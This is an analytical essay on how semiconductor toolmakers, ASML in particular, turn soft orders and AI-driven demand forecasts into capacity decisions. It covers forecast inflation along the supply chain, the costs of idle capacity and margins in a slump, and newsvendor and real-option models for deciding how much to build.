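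The chipmaker retaliated too, cancelling more orders from toolmakers that had delivered late over the previous six months. Each additional unit of lateness, apparently a month, was associated with about 21% higher odds of cancellation, or roughly five percentage points at the average cancellation rate. Terwiesch and colleagues report an increase of 19 percentage points per week, but they misread their coefficient of 0.19, which measures a change in log-odds.

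The researchers interpret these results as tit-for-tat, with each side punishing the other for past behavior. But a chipmaker that expects a supplier to be late might forecast extra tools simply as insurance. The industry's boom-and-bust cycle could also produce some of the pattern by itself. Toolmakers were probably latest during the boom of 2000, and customers cancelled heavily in 2001 because they no longer needed the machines. The researchers accounted for the state of the market only with a yes-or-no measure, which can't distinguish a mild slowdown from a collapse.

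Late deliveries lead customers to inflate their forecasts, and inflated forecasts lead to cancellations, which make the toolmaker slower to act on the next forecast. This loop matters more for the toolmaker's planning than customers' motives do, and a shortage can start it even when no one has behaved badly.

### Applying the studies to new capacity

Both studies are about 25 years old and involve an exceptionally powerful customer. The chipmaker in Terwiesch and colleagues' study was the world's most important buyer of chip tools and could insist on terms that toolmakers might have refused a smaller company. ASML is in a stronger position today as the only maker of EUV systems. It can ask customers to commit earlier, which should make their forecasts more reliable. But customers that can't buy elsewhere also have more reason to inflate their forecasts in a shortage, so conversion rates may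 not have improved.

Both studies are also limited to when to start a machine, and don't address whether to build a new assembly hall. A toolmaker that starts a machine too soon wastes some parts and a few months of work, though it may find another buyer. A new hall lasts for years and serves every customer, so the relevant error is the one in the total forecast.

The total forecast is more accurate if customers' errors are independent, because some cancel out. With ten customers of equal size, each typically off by 30%, the total would then typically be off by about 9.5%. If all ten depend on the same AI spending, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the total could be off by the full 30%. A toolmaker can learn little about this shared risk from its long experience with each customer.

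### From AI developer to toolmaker

A toolmaker's forecast of AI demand starts with an estimate made several companies away. An AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic estimates how much computing it will need and arranges to rent it from a cloud company. The cloud company orders processors from a chip designer such as Nvidia, or designs its own. The designer books production at TSMC and needs memory from companies such as SK Hynix. TSMC and the memory makers then plan their tool purchases.

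That makes four handovers. If the recipient at each one counts on only 80% of the increase it is told to expect, the toolmaker will plan for 41% of the increase that the developer expected. At 90% it will plan for 66%, and at 70% for just 24%. Exaggeration compounds in the same way. If each company adds 20% to protect itself, the forecast more than doubles by the time it reaches the toolmaker. A toolmaker that sees only the last forecast can't tell whether it has been discounted or exaggerated.

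A modest cut to a demand forecast also causes a larger percentage cut in tool orders. In the earlier example, chipmakers have 1,200 tools installed and replace 5% each year. If they expect to need 40% more capacity, they buy 540 tools. If they lower their estimate of total demand by a tenth, they plan for 26% growth and buy 372 tools, 31% fewer.

Chipmakers try to shorten this chain by questioning the companies further along it. In January 2026, TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on capital investment that year, up from $40.9 billion in 2025. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst raised the possibility of an AI bubble, and chief executive C.C. Wei replied that he was "very nervous" too.

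Wei said he had spent three or four months talking to his customers and to all the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked that they could afford their plans. When he asked about electricity, one told him that it had been working on its power supply for five or six years and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck. TSMC also looked at supplies of turbines, server racks and cooling equipment.

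The cloud companies wanted TSMC to expand and had little to lose by sounding confident, so their assurances have the same weakness as a soft order. Their finances, power supplies and building sites are better evidence because they are harder to exaggerate. But these show only that the companies can pay for the chips and power them, not that they will still want more in three years. Wei said he didn't know whether the industry could have several good years in a row.

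So far his checks have been too cautious. In January, TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30% in dollars. By July it expected slightly more than 40% and had raised its capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In October it raised the growth forecast again, to about 44%, according to 张's *台积电法说会*. Third-quarter revenue rose from $33.1 billion in 2025, as given in TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), to $46.7 billion a year later. A toolmaker that had discounted TSMC's January plans by the 30% typical of the older study would have badly underestimated what TSMC wanted in 2026.

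박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reported in October that TSMC had sent a team to the United States to inspect power supplies and data-center construction. After allowing for limits on power and construction and for its customers' finances, TSMC still estimated that demand exceeded supply, and it expected a tighter market in 2027. According to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, Wei also said that customers were raising their requests even as TSMC expanded, so he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. Either a real surge in demand or phantom orders could make requests rise during a shortage, so TSMC's separate estimate of demand is more useful to a toolmaker than the requests themselves.

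Public remarks about tool supply need the same care. In July TSMC said it always planned with tool suppliers well in advance and foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. By October it described tool supply as tight.

Memory makers have tried to get their customers to commit to long-term agreements. Samsung said in July that it planned to sell 60% to 70% of its memory output this way (박, 2026, *AI CEO들 "속도조절" 외치는데…반도체 현장은 "물량 더 달라*). Micron had signed 16 such agreements, 14 of which guaranteed it about $100 billion in minimum revenue over their terms. By late October, SK Hynix had agreements with 14 major customers (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). These agreements usually last three to five years (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*).

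A contract with guaranteed revenue is much better evidence than a forecast, but it commits the memory maker's customer and doesn't commit the memory maker to buy tools. Micron could still cancel a soft order for tools even with its $100 billion guaranteed. The boom also gives memory makers a strong reason to overstate their needs. SK Hynix's operating margin was 80% in the third quarter of 2026, so losing output because it lacked a tool would cost it a great deal, while placing an extra soft order would cost it little or nothing.

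Not everyone trusts the demand behind these agreements. In *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (Lee, 2026), Jim Handy of the research firm Objective Analysis warned that memory prices could fall back to their 2024 levels if cloud companies cut their AI spending. Samsung's and SK Hynix's shares had by then fallen by about a third in three months. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) describes industry discussion of chipmakers giving AI customers financial support. If a supplier has to fund its customer's purchases, the orders depend partly on the supplier's own money and are weaker evidence of demand.

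AI developers could also slow down by choice. In September, chip shares fell after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace of AI development, but an unnamed memory-industry source told 박 that customers were still asking for more. That is some reassurance about current orders, but demand could still fall during the three to five years that the contracts cover. Toolmakers had full order books shortly before the crash of 2001.

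Much of this evidence is second-hand by the time it reaches a toolmaker. When ASML reported its customers' confidence in January 2026, for example, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, spoke of a "strong belief that the AI demand is real" (Wang, *ASML executives bet on chip demand strength past 2025*). But one of ASML's largest customers had just formed its view by questioning the cloud companies. If TSMC, Samsung and Micron all got their optimism from the same few buyers, a toolmaker shouldn't count it as three separate confirmations.

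### Estimating the orders

A toolmaker, or an outsider judging one, can turn soft orders into a rough forecast in four steps. For example, a toolmaker might have soft orders for 100 tools to be delivered next year.

The first step is to estimate each customer's conversion rate by comparing past forecasts, all made equally far ahead, with what the customer went on to buy. It's best to count every tool bought, including any the customer never forecast, because purchases can exceed the forecast in a surge. If those records aren't available, the two studies suggest a rate of 70% in a boom and 53% for a period that includes the start of a crash. The rate could reach 100% or more if customers keep raising their plans, as TSMC did in 2026.

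Next, the toolmaker should check for double ordering by adding up the chip sales that all the customers are planning for and comparing the total with a separate estimate of what cloud companies can buy and power. If three memory makers each plan to win 40% of the same market, their plans add up to 120% of it, so at least some of the tools they forecast won't be needed. A past conversion rate already reflects the usual overlap, so the toolmaker should correct only for the excess. If plans normally add up to 110%, it should multiply its estimate by 110/120, or about 0.92.

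The toolmaker should then allow for delays, because a postponed tool is still a sale but doesn't require capacity in the year the customer first forecast. The table assumes that a fifth of the tools customers eventually buy are postponed to the following year. Next year's total should also include any tools postponed from this year.

| Conversion rate | Tools eventually bought | Tools needed next year |
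|---|---|---|
| 53% | 49 | 39 |
| 70% | 64 | 51 |
| 100% | 92 | 73 |

The same 100 soft orders could mean anywhere from 39 to 73 tools next year. A planner should keep the whole range, because the middle figure doesn't show that every customer's forecast could fail at once. Customers can help by forecasting in ranges, as the chipmaker that Terwiesch and colleagues studied began to do after their research. A promise to buy "between 5 and 10 tools" shows a supplier how sure the customer is.

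The last step is to look for signs that a particular forecast is inflated:

- It rises when the toolmaker's delivery times lengthen, although the customer's own sales outlook hasn't changed.
- The customer has nowhere to put the tools. A fab under construction, with power and matching orders for other kinds of tool, is costly to fake.
- Delivery dates keep moving back while the number of tools stays the same or grows.
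- The customer wants its place in the queue but refuses to pay anything towards it, even a cancellation fee.
- The customer's own buyers need loans from their suppliers to pay for their chips.

None of these signs proves that a customer is exaggerating. A chipmaker may postpone tools because its building is late, and a small one may refuse a fee because it is short of cash. If several signs appear together, the toolmaker should use a lower conversion rate for that customer and ask for a firmer commitment before adding capacity to serve it.

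## Counting what new capacity costs and what idle capacity costs

A toolmaker that has estimated its orders still has to work out what it would lose if they never came. The loss depends on how much it spends and how much of that spending it can undo.

### The main costs

The table gives the main costs for ASML, mostly from the annual accounts in ASML (2025). The loan figure comes from *ASML FY2025 Annual Report Deep Dive* (Jason, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's American filing. Zeiss is Carl Zeiss SMT, the German company that makes the optics for all of ASML's lithography systems.

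| Cost | ASML's figure for 2025 | Who pays | What the payer can recover if demand fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | €1.03 billion added | Mostly ASML | Much of it, if the building can wait for the next boom |
| Machinery and test equipment | €0.47 billion added | ASML | Little |
| Assemblers and other factory staff | 11,124 full-time posts | ASML | Future pay, but not training |
| Installers, service engineers and sales staff | 10,235 full-time posts | ASML | The same, though service work continues |
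| Parts and services on order | €12.7 billion committed | ASML and its suppliers | Most, if ASML cancels in time |
| Stock of parts and tools | €11.4 billion | Largely customers, in advance payments | Most, unless designs change |
| Optics capacity | €1.9 billion lent to Zeiss | Zeiss and ASML | Whatever Zeiss can repay |

By October 2026, ASML expected its supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, even with the 30% increase planned for 2027, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

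If every cost rose in proportion, ASML would need about €3.4 billion of extra inventory and €2.0 billion of buildings and machinery to expand capacity by 30%. It would also need 3,300 more factory staff, who would cost about €0.5 billion a year at its average pay. ASML originally paid €11.5 billion for its current buildings and machinery, and production seems to use 58% of them, judging by how the company divides up depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its life. The €2.0 billion is 30% of production's share. The actual cost could be lower because ASML has already been enlarging its factories in Veldhoven in the Netherlands and Wilton in the United States.

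ASML could afford to build new capacity. It reported that it returned €8.5 billion to shareholders in 2025, while its spending on property, plant and equipment fell from €2.07 billion to €1.57 billion.

### Buildings and the second Eindhoven campus

On 8 September 2026 ASML began building a second industrial campus in Eindhoven, about 7 kilometres from its main site in Veldhoven. It will cover about 350,000 square metres and could eventually hold 20,000 workplaces. Neither ASML (2026) nor Sterling's *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing facilities in major expansion* gives a cost.

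ASML expects to finish the first phase in 2029, with production, logistics and offices for at least 3,000 employees. Most of them will move from existing sites, so that number doesn't measure the added capacity. The added capacity will probably come from the space they vacate and from what ASML calls a flow factory, which borrows methods from car and aircraft production to move materials and work through the building more efficiently. Earlier in the year, Techzine's *ASML to build large new campus in Eindhoven* (2026) reported that ASML aimed to have 5,000 employees there by 2028, so the first phase now looks smaller and later.

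The city of Eindhoven will carry the cost of at least some of the land. It plans to lease ASML about 307,900 square metres in phases, according to its *Voornemen tot vestiging van een erfpachtrecht op gronden bekend als BIC-cluster Noord* (2026). If ASML pays for each phase only as it takes up the land, it can stop early without paying for the rest.

Taxpayers also pay some of the cost around the site. National, provincial and regional authorities are putting €2.51 billion into public facilities in the region and a national training plan by 2030. The government based the package on the chip industry's investment plans and said it would adjust the package if those plans changed (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands to invest €2.5 billion to strengthen business climate*, 2024). ASML had some leverage. Sterling recalls that in 2024 the company threatened to put new manufacturing abroad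 unless officials provided permits, better roads and electrical connections.

A toolmaker can keep an idle building for the next boom more easily than idle equipment. ASML depreciates its buildings over up to 45 years and its machinery over at most seven. Test equipment for one model may be out of date before demand returns.

The cost of new capacity includes equipment as well as buildings, though people often count only the buildings. When Zeiss opened an earlier optics factory in Oberkochen, it had spent about €150 million on buildings and infrastructure and more than €300 million on production and measuring equipment, according to Evertiq's *Carl Zeiss SMT opens new facility*. Equipment therefore made up about two-thirds of the total. Small extensions can be costly too. At Roßdorf, Zeiss spent over €20 million, or about €67,000 per square metre, on 300 square metres of cleanroom that made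 room for four more tools (Zeiss, 2025).

### Assemblers and installers

Once a factory is open, its staff cost far more than its building. Depreciation on all ASML's buildings came to €212 million in 2025, while its factory and supply-chain staff cost about €1.7 billion, assuming they earn the company's average.

Temporary contracts make that cost easier to cut, but shift the risk to the workers. ASML had only 689 temporary staff at the end of 2025, down from 2,107 two years earlier, so it can now cut few jobs without laying off permanent employees.

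ASML also announced about 1,700 job cuts in January 2026 (Xinhua, *ASML starts building new manufacturing campus to meet growing demand*, 2026). The cuts were part of a reorganisation of its technology and IT departments, so they are poor evidence that it was reducing its capacity to build tools.

Planners often count the pay saved by layoffs and forget the cost of rehiring. In Anderson and colleagues' machine-tool model, training takes five years. If an ASML recruit's output rose steadily from half to full over that time, the company would lose 1.25 years' work, worth about €190,000 at its average pay. A layoff would then save money only if the slump lasted more than 15 months, or longer once severance pay and the trainers' time are included. The break-even point would change if assembling a lithography system takes more or less training than building a machine tool.

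ASML faced this choice in the last deep crash. It took €138 million of restructuring and impairment charges in the fourth quarter of 2008, but chief executive Eric Meurice planned to keep enough manufacturing capacity to raise production "without lengthy lead times", as Silicon Semiconductor reported. ASML shipped 11 systems in the first quarter of 2009 and 34 in the same quarter a year later, so keeping spare capacity was probably right.

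### Parts and working capital

A toolmaker must commit to buying parts long before it delivers the finished tools. Most of ASML's purchase contracts let it delay or cancel deliveries from suppliers up to agreed dates, which ASML says gives it flexibility in a cyclical industry. Cancelling protects ASML but may leave the supplier with half-finished parts that fit no other machine.

Parts and unfinished tools also tie up cash as working capital. ASML holds inventory worth about eleven months of its cost of sales, and customers fund much of it. At the end of 2025, ASML had net contract liabilities of €18.9 billion, mostly for goods and services that customers had paid for, or had to pay for, before delivery. But ASML refunded some down payments during the year, so this funding isn't always secure.

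A fast expansion can still drain cash. ASML's cash and short-term investments fell from €13.3 billion at the end of 2025 to €7.6 billion in the middle of 2026. In the first quarter alone its cash fell by €4.9 billion, according to ASML's *Financial statements US GAAP Q1 2026* (2026). Dividends, share buybacks and debt repayments accounted for €2.3 billion of that. Operations and investments used about €2.7 billion, even though ASML made a profit of €2.8 billion. Some of the drain may be due to timing, because ASML had sold €3.5 billion of its claims to future down payments during 2025 and so received that cash early.

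In a slump, toolmakers can recover cash by running down their stock. ASML lost €117 million in the first quarter of 2009, yet its operations brought in €82 million because it had cut its working capital by more than €300 million. But it can't recover the value of parts that become obsolete. Even in 2025, a good year, ASML set aside €469 million for obsolete or surplus stock, mainly because of technical and design changes. The losses could be much larger if a model became obsolete before a slump ended.

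### How idleness cuts the margin

Gross margin is gross profit as a share of sales. The company incurs some costs, such as parts, only when it builds a tool. Depreciation and the pay of retained staff are fixed, at least for a while. When the company builds fewer tools, each has to cover more of the fixed cost.

ASML's sales fell from €919 million in the first quarter of 2008 to €184 million in the first quarter of 2009. Its gross margin fell from 40.6% to 6.7%, which ASML (2009) put down to "extraordinarily low net sales levels". Write *S* for quarterly sales, *F* for fixed manufacturing and service costs, and *k* for the share of each euro of sales left after the costs that vary with output. Then

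gross margin = *k* − *F* / *S*

The two quarters together imply that *k* was 49% and *F* was €78 million. In early 2008 ASML could spread that €78 million over 50 systems, or about €1.6 million each. A year later it had only 11 systems, with an average price of €9.2 million, and each had to cover €7.1 million. Service work covered some of the cost in both quarters, so these amounts per system are a little too high.

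A formula with two unknowns will always fit two quarters, so the test is how well it fits other quarters. The forecasts in the table come from ASML and ASML (2009), and the later results from ASML (2010).

| Quarter | Sales, € million | Margin ASML gave | Margin from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second of 2009 (forecast) | 210–230 | about 9% | 14% |
| Third of 2009 (forecast) | about 450 | about 30% | 32% |
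| Fourth of 2009 | 581 | 38% | 36% |
| First of 2010 | 742 | 40.3% | 39% |

The formula is within about five points each time, which suggests that volume explains most of the fall and recovery. It leaves out cost cuts, which ASML credited with part of the improvement in 2010, and changes in what ASML sold. Four of the 11 systems sold in early 2009 were second-hand. Quarterly figures also exaggerate the fall. For the first nine months of 2009, ASML reported a margin of 23.4% on 45 systems, down from 39.7% on 126 a year earlier.

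Accounting rules make the cost of idle capacity appear quickly. When a factory runs at its normal rate, ASML includes a share of the fixed cost in the value of each tool in stock and counts it as an expense when it sells the tool. If output drops below normal, ASML counts some of the fixed cost as an expense in that same period.

ASML made a gross profit of only €12 million in early 2009, a margin of 6.7%, but its sales still covered the cost of running its factories. It made an operating loss of about €147 million because it also spent €118 million on research and development and €41 million on selling and administration.

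In 2025 ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development, three times its capital spending, mainly to develop and improve its products. It would have needed to do most of that work even if it had planned to build half as many tools, so it is a mistake to treat research as a cost of capacity. Adding research to capital spending would make expansion look four times as expensive.

### What a slump would do to ASML now

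Between January and October, ASML raised its 2026 forecast for gross margin from 51%–53% to about 56%, and for sales from €34 billion–€39 billion to €44 billion–€45 billion. In ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief financial officer Roger Dassen attributed the margin improvement partly to higher volume, which covers fixed costs better, and partly to strong sales of EUV and immersion systems and upgrades of machines already in use.

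These forecasts help set a range for today's fixed costs. If volume explained the whole improvement, the midpoints would imply fixed costs of about €8.1 billion a year, or 18% of 2026 sales. That is too high, because the product mix and upgrades also helped. If fixed costs were 8.5% of sales, as in early 2008, they would be €3.8 billion. The next table shows the margin at both levels if ASML kept its fixed costs, prices and product mix unchanged.

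| Fall in yearly sales from the 2026 level | Margin if fixed costs are 8.5% of 2026 sales | Margin if they are 18% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 56% |
| 30% | 52% | 48% |
| 58%, as from 2007 to 2009 | 44% | 31% |
| 80%, as in the worst quarter of 2009 | 22% | −17% |

ASML's sales are unlikely to fall by 80% over a whole year. That would leave them at about €9 billion, less than the roughly €12 billion the company expects from service and upgrades alone in 2026.

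The 58% fall in the last deep crash is a more useful test. ASML was spending about €1.6 billion a quarter on research, selling and administration in the second half of 2026. If it kept spending at that rate, its result for the year after such a fall would range from a €0.6 billion loss to a €1.9 billion profit. It would lose most of its profit, but its survival wouldn't be threatened.

An idle extension would hurt ASML much less. If fixed costs grow in line with capacity, a 30% extension left unused would cost between €1.1 billion and €2.4 billion a year, or 2.5 to 5.5 points of gross margin at 2026 sales. ASML can afford that more easily than in 2009, when its starting margin was lower.

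### Why suppliers may be more cautious

Many suppliers are less able than toolmakers to absorb the cost of idle capacity. Suppose a toolmaker with a gross margin of 56% and a parts maker with a margin of 10% each build an extension, with fixed costs equal to 15% of the sales it could support. The toolmaker would need about three months of full production to pay for an idle year, while the parts maker would need eighteen. The parts maker could therefore sensibly refuse to build even if both companies believed the same forecast.

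How much idle capacity hurts a supplier also depends on what else it sells. Cymer, which made light sources for lithography systems and later became part of ASML, shipped only nine light sources in the first quarter of 2009. Its costs included about $3.2 million for idle capacity, roughly 6% of revenue, according to NS Energy (2009). Its gross margin was still 38.1%, far above ASML's. Cymer earned $40.9 million, nearly three-quarters of its revenue, from products for light sources already in use. A supplier whose parts seldom need replacing has much less of this revenue when new sales fall.

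Zeiss has healthy profits but depends heavily on ASML. According to ASML's accounts for 2025, Zeiss earned €1.3 billion on sales of €5.0 billion, a net margin of 26%, not far below ASML's own 29%. Jason reports that ASML bought €4.4 billion of goods and services from Zeiss that year. The two figures cover slightly different periods, but ASML clearly accounts for most of Zeiss's sales, perhaps nearly nine-tenths. If ASML stopped ordering, Zeiss could hardly fill a hall built for lithography optics with other work.

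Zeiss's caution can directly limit ASML's output. Oberkochen and Wetzlar are the only places where anyone can build the optical columns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026), and ASML acknowledges that Zeiss's capacity limits the number of systems it can make. If ASML had room to assemble 85 EUV systems but Zeiss could supply optics for only 75, ASML would ship 75 and leave some of its new space idle.

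ASML therefore helps pay for Zeiss's expansion. It increased its loans to Zeiss by €470 million in 2025 and also had €1.2 billion of advance payments outstanding at the end of the year. Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres of production and related space at Oberkochen and building another factory in Wetzlar, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026). Its long-term assets grew from €1.9 billion to €3.1 billion in a year.

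A loan gives Zeiss the money to build but doesn't remove the risk, because Zeiss has to repay it even if ASML orders less than expected. ASML takes on risk too, because Zeiss would find repayment hardest when ASML's own sales were weak, and because ASML owns 24.9% of the business and would share in any losses.

ASML can't easily do the same for all of its roughly 5,100 suppliers, and any one that makes an essential part can hold up a tool. ASML's purchase commitments give them limited reassurance, because only €1.4 billion of the €12.7 billion outstanding at the end of 2025 fell due more than two years ahead. A supplier deciding whether to put up a building that will last for decades has to rely mostly on orders ASML hasn't yet placed.

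## Working out how much capacity a toolmaker will choose to build

A toolmaker can work out how much capacity to build from its estimates of future orders and the cost of idle capacity. With margins like ASML's, the simplest calculation gives a capacity well above expected demand. The figure is lower if customers will wait for their tools or if the toolmaker gains by deciding later.

### The rule for the last unit

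Suppose a toolmaker could add enough capacity to build one more tool a year. The capacity costs 20 a year whether or not the toolmaker uses it. Each tool earns a margin of 100, which is its price minus the costs that arise only if the toolmaker builds it. If there is a 60% chance that demand will be high enough to use the added capacity, it earns 60 a year on average and is worth adding. Each further addition is less likely to be used, so the toolmaker should stop when the chance has dropped to 20%, where the average margin equals the cost of the capacity.

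Write *D* for demand, *K* for capacity, *c* for the yearly cost of a unit of capacity and *m* for the margin per tool. The toolmaker should expand until

P(*D* > *K*) = *c* / *m*

This is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare applies it to factories. If demand follows a normal distribution, the right capacity is average demand plus *z* standard deviations, where *z* depends on what chance of a shortage the firm will accept. In the lecture's example, falling a kilogram short of demand costs $5.3 million, while the capacity to make that kilogram costs about $51,000, so the firm should accept a shortage only about 1% of the time.

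Suppose the toolmaker expects demand for 100 tools, with a standard deviation of 30. A 20% chance of shortage corresponds to a *z* of 0.84, so the toolmaker should build capacity for 125 tools. On average it would sell 97 and leave nearly a quarter of its capacity idle, but it would still make more money than if it built less.

A standard deviation of 30% is a moderate assumption. The industry's yearly sales growth had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points from 2018 to 2025, and about 75 points in the seven years listed earlier from around the 2000 and 2007 peaks.

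The cost of 20 is realistic for ASML, because the fixed costs estimated earlier, 8.5% to 18% of 2026 sales, would be 13% to 24% of the margin. With the same uncertainty about demand, ASML should build 121 to 134 units of capacity for every 100 tools it expects to sell. This estimate leaves out the return investors want and assumes that new capacity costs as much as old. Even so, high margins alone are a reason to build more capacity than expected sales require.

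Suppliers with thin margins should build less. The parts maker in the earlier example had a gross margin of 10% and fixed costs of 15% of sales, so fixed costs take up 60% of its margin before those costs. It should build 92 units, while a toolmaker with a gross margin of 56% and fixed costs at the same share of sales should build 124. If every tool needs one part from this supplier, the toolmaker can't ship more than 92 tools.

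In practice, companies often plan for a single sales forecast. Van Mieghem (2003) noted in *Capacity Management, Investment, and Hedging*, a review of research on capacity decisions, that commercial planning software often considered only one. A company that plans this way builds 100 units, and its accounts look efficient because little capacity stands idle.

ASML seems to have planned its 2027 capacity much this way. On its July 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Roger Dassen described 85 low-NA EUV systems as the balance between what customers wanted and what ASML had asked of its supply chain, according to Statementdog's transcript, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). If 85 was ASML's best estimate of demand, adding 25% for uncertainty would have meant capacity for about 106. By October, ASML expected to fall short.

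Building too little hurts the toolmaker less than it hurts its customers. With capacity for 100 tools instead of 125, the toolmaker in the example earns about 5% less on average, but chipmakers receive 9% fewer tools. A manager could reasonably accept earning 5% less to avoid the stress of building more.

The rule also explains why a toolmaker may do little to prepare for a surge that it considers possible but unlikely. If the example includes a 10% chance that demand triples, the best capacity rises from 125 to only 137, and a 10% chance of tenfold growth gives the same result. The size of the surge starts to matter when its probability passes 20%, because every unit up to the surge level then has a better than 20% chance of selling. The best capacity then jumps to 300 in the case where demand might triple. Someone who wants a toolmaker to prepare for a takeoff therefore has to persuade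 it that a takeoff is likely, or change its costs. Persuading it that a takeoff would be enormous isn't enough, unless tools would also sell at much higher margins.

### When customers wait

The calculation so far assumes that the toolmaker loses every order it can't fill. Many customers would wait instead. If a share *w* of unfilled orders wait and the toolmaker fills them later, a missing unit of capacity costs it only the margin on the rest, and the rule becomes

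P(*D* > *K*) = *c* / [*m* (1 − *w*)]

The table uses the same cost, margin and demand as before.

| Share of unfilled orders that wait | Margin lost per unfilled order | Chance of shortage the toolmaker accepts | Capacity it builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | 125 |
| 30% | 70 | 29% | 117 |
| 50% | 50 | 40% | 108 |
| 60% | 40 | 50% | 100 |
| 70% | 30 | 67% | 87 |

A toolmaker whose customers mostly wait should therefore build less than it expects to sell, even if its margin is five times the cost of capacity. It also has less reason to build for an unlikely surge in demand. If customers will wait for half of their unfilled orders, the surge must be at least 40% likely before the toolmaker should build for it.

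These figures hold only if later capacity can serve the waiting orders at no extra cost. With capacity for 87 tools and average demand of 100, the toolmaker would leave about 20 orders unfilled in a typical year, and about 14 of those customers would wait. It would have only about seven idle slots a year to serve them, so the queue would grow until the toolmaker expanded or customers gave up. A capacity of 87 therefore makes sense only for a year or two before an expansion.

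If the toolmaker must pay another 20 for the capacity to fill each waiting order, it keeps 80 of the margin when it serves the customer late. If 70% of orders wait, the best capacity is then 103 instead of 87. Much of the apparent case for building below expected demand came from assuming that later capacity is free.

ASML's recent experience suggests that customers do wait, at least for some months. In 2025 it had its optics supplier, Zeiss, prepare for far fewer immersion systems than customers ended up wanting. Shipments were weak in the first half of 2026, and Dassen expected ASML to make up much of the shortfall in the second half. The shortfall delayed some sales but apparently lost ASML few of them. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), some customers have asked about placing orders for 2029 and 2030.

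Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that interest in a future order may not become a sale. A customer may wait for a year and then cancel because the boom has ended, as many did in 2001. Suppose customers agree to wait on 70% of unfilled orders but cancel a third of those before the toolmaker can deliver. Only 47% of the unfilled orders then become sales, and the best capacity rises from 87 to about 110. Fear of a crash, usually a reason to build less, is here a reason to build more, because the toolmaker has to sell while customers are still buying.

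Upgrades may instead reduce how much capacity a toolmaker chooses to build. A chipmaker that can't get a new machine may pay to speed up an old one, and ASML earned €3.3 billion from service and upgrades in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose half of unfilled orders wait, and each unfilled order also leads to an upgrade with a margin of 10. A missing unit of capacity then costs the toolmaker 40, and the best capacity falls from 108 to 100. ASML may sell many of these upgrades even without a shortage, and those wouldn't change the calculation.

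### The option to wait

The newsvendor rule assumes that the toolmaker has to decide now, but the toolmaker could watch demand for another year first. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck identified three features that most investments share to some degree. As Van Mieghem summarises them, the investor can't recover the full cost after a change of mind, the rewards are uncertain, and the investor has some choice about timing. Together these make waiting valuable, and an investor gives up that value by building.

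Suppose a plant costs 100. It will be worth 180 if a surge in demand lasts and 40 if the surge fades, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The plant is worth 110 on average, so building now gains 10 on average.

Now suppose the toolmaker waits a year to see whether the surge lasts. If it fades, the toolmaker doesn't build and loses nothing. If it lasts, the toolmaker builds the plant and gains 60, which is 80 less 20 for the sales it missed. Waiting is worth half of 60, or 30, which is three times as much as building now, so the toolmaker would do better to wait even though the plant looked profitable.

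Building now is better than waiting if the loss from waiting exceeds 60, because waiting is then worth less than 10 (half of 20). Building now is also better if the toolmaker is confident enough that the surge will last. The table shows how confident it has to be.

| Loss from waiting a year if the surge lasts | Building now is better if the chance that it lasts exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 20 | 75% |
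| 40 | 60% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 80 | 43% |

The gain from waiting depends on how much the toolmaker would lose in the bad case, because waiting helps only by letting it avoid that loss. If the plant were worth 140 in the good case and 80 in the bad one, it would still be worth 110 on average, and building now would still gain 10. But the loss in the bad case would be smaller, so waiting would also gain 10.

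Pindyck (1986), in *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (published in the *American Economic Review* in 1988), extended this reasoning from whether to build a plant to how large to make it. In his model, demand drifts up and down unpredictably, and the firm can never recover what it spends on capacity but can always add more later.

In Pindyck's numerical example, the firm would install 1.5 units if it knew that demand would stay at its present level. If demand instead has a volatility of 20% a year, each extra unit is worth more because the firm can use it in good years and leave it idle in bad ones. A firm that considered only this would install about 2.3 units, much as the newsvendor rule gives 125 when expected demand is 100. But uncertainty raises the value of waiting even more, so a firm that also counts what it gives up by building now should install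 only 0.67 units.

The level of demand at which the firm should own a whole unit of capacity is 1.5 if demand never changes, 2.45 with a volatility of 20% and 3.44 with a volatility of 40%. Pindyck considers 20% a conservative figure for many industries. He also cites earlier work in which a firm should, in many cases, invest only if a project is worth at least twice its direct cost.

A firm that follows this model expands in spurts, and only when demand rises above its previous peak. Toolmakers would therefore have had little reason to add capacity in 2010, when the industry's sales jumped 148% but were still below their 2007 level. Sales are now at record levels, so under this model toolmakers have a reason to expand.

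Pindyck assumes that new capacity appears instantly, so a firm misses almost no sales by waiting. This makes waiting look better than it is for a toolmaker, which may miss much of a surge in demand if it needs two or three years to build. Van Mieghem notes that when demand is growing unpredictably and capacity takes time to add, firms can protect themselves by expanding earlier or in larger steps.

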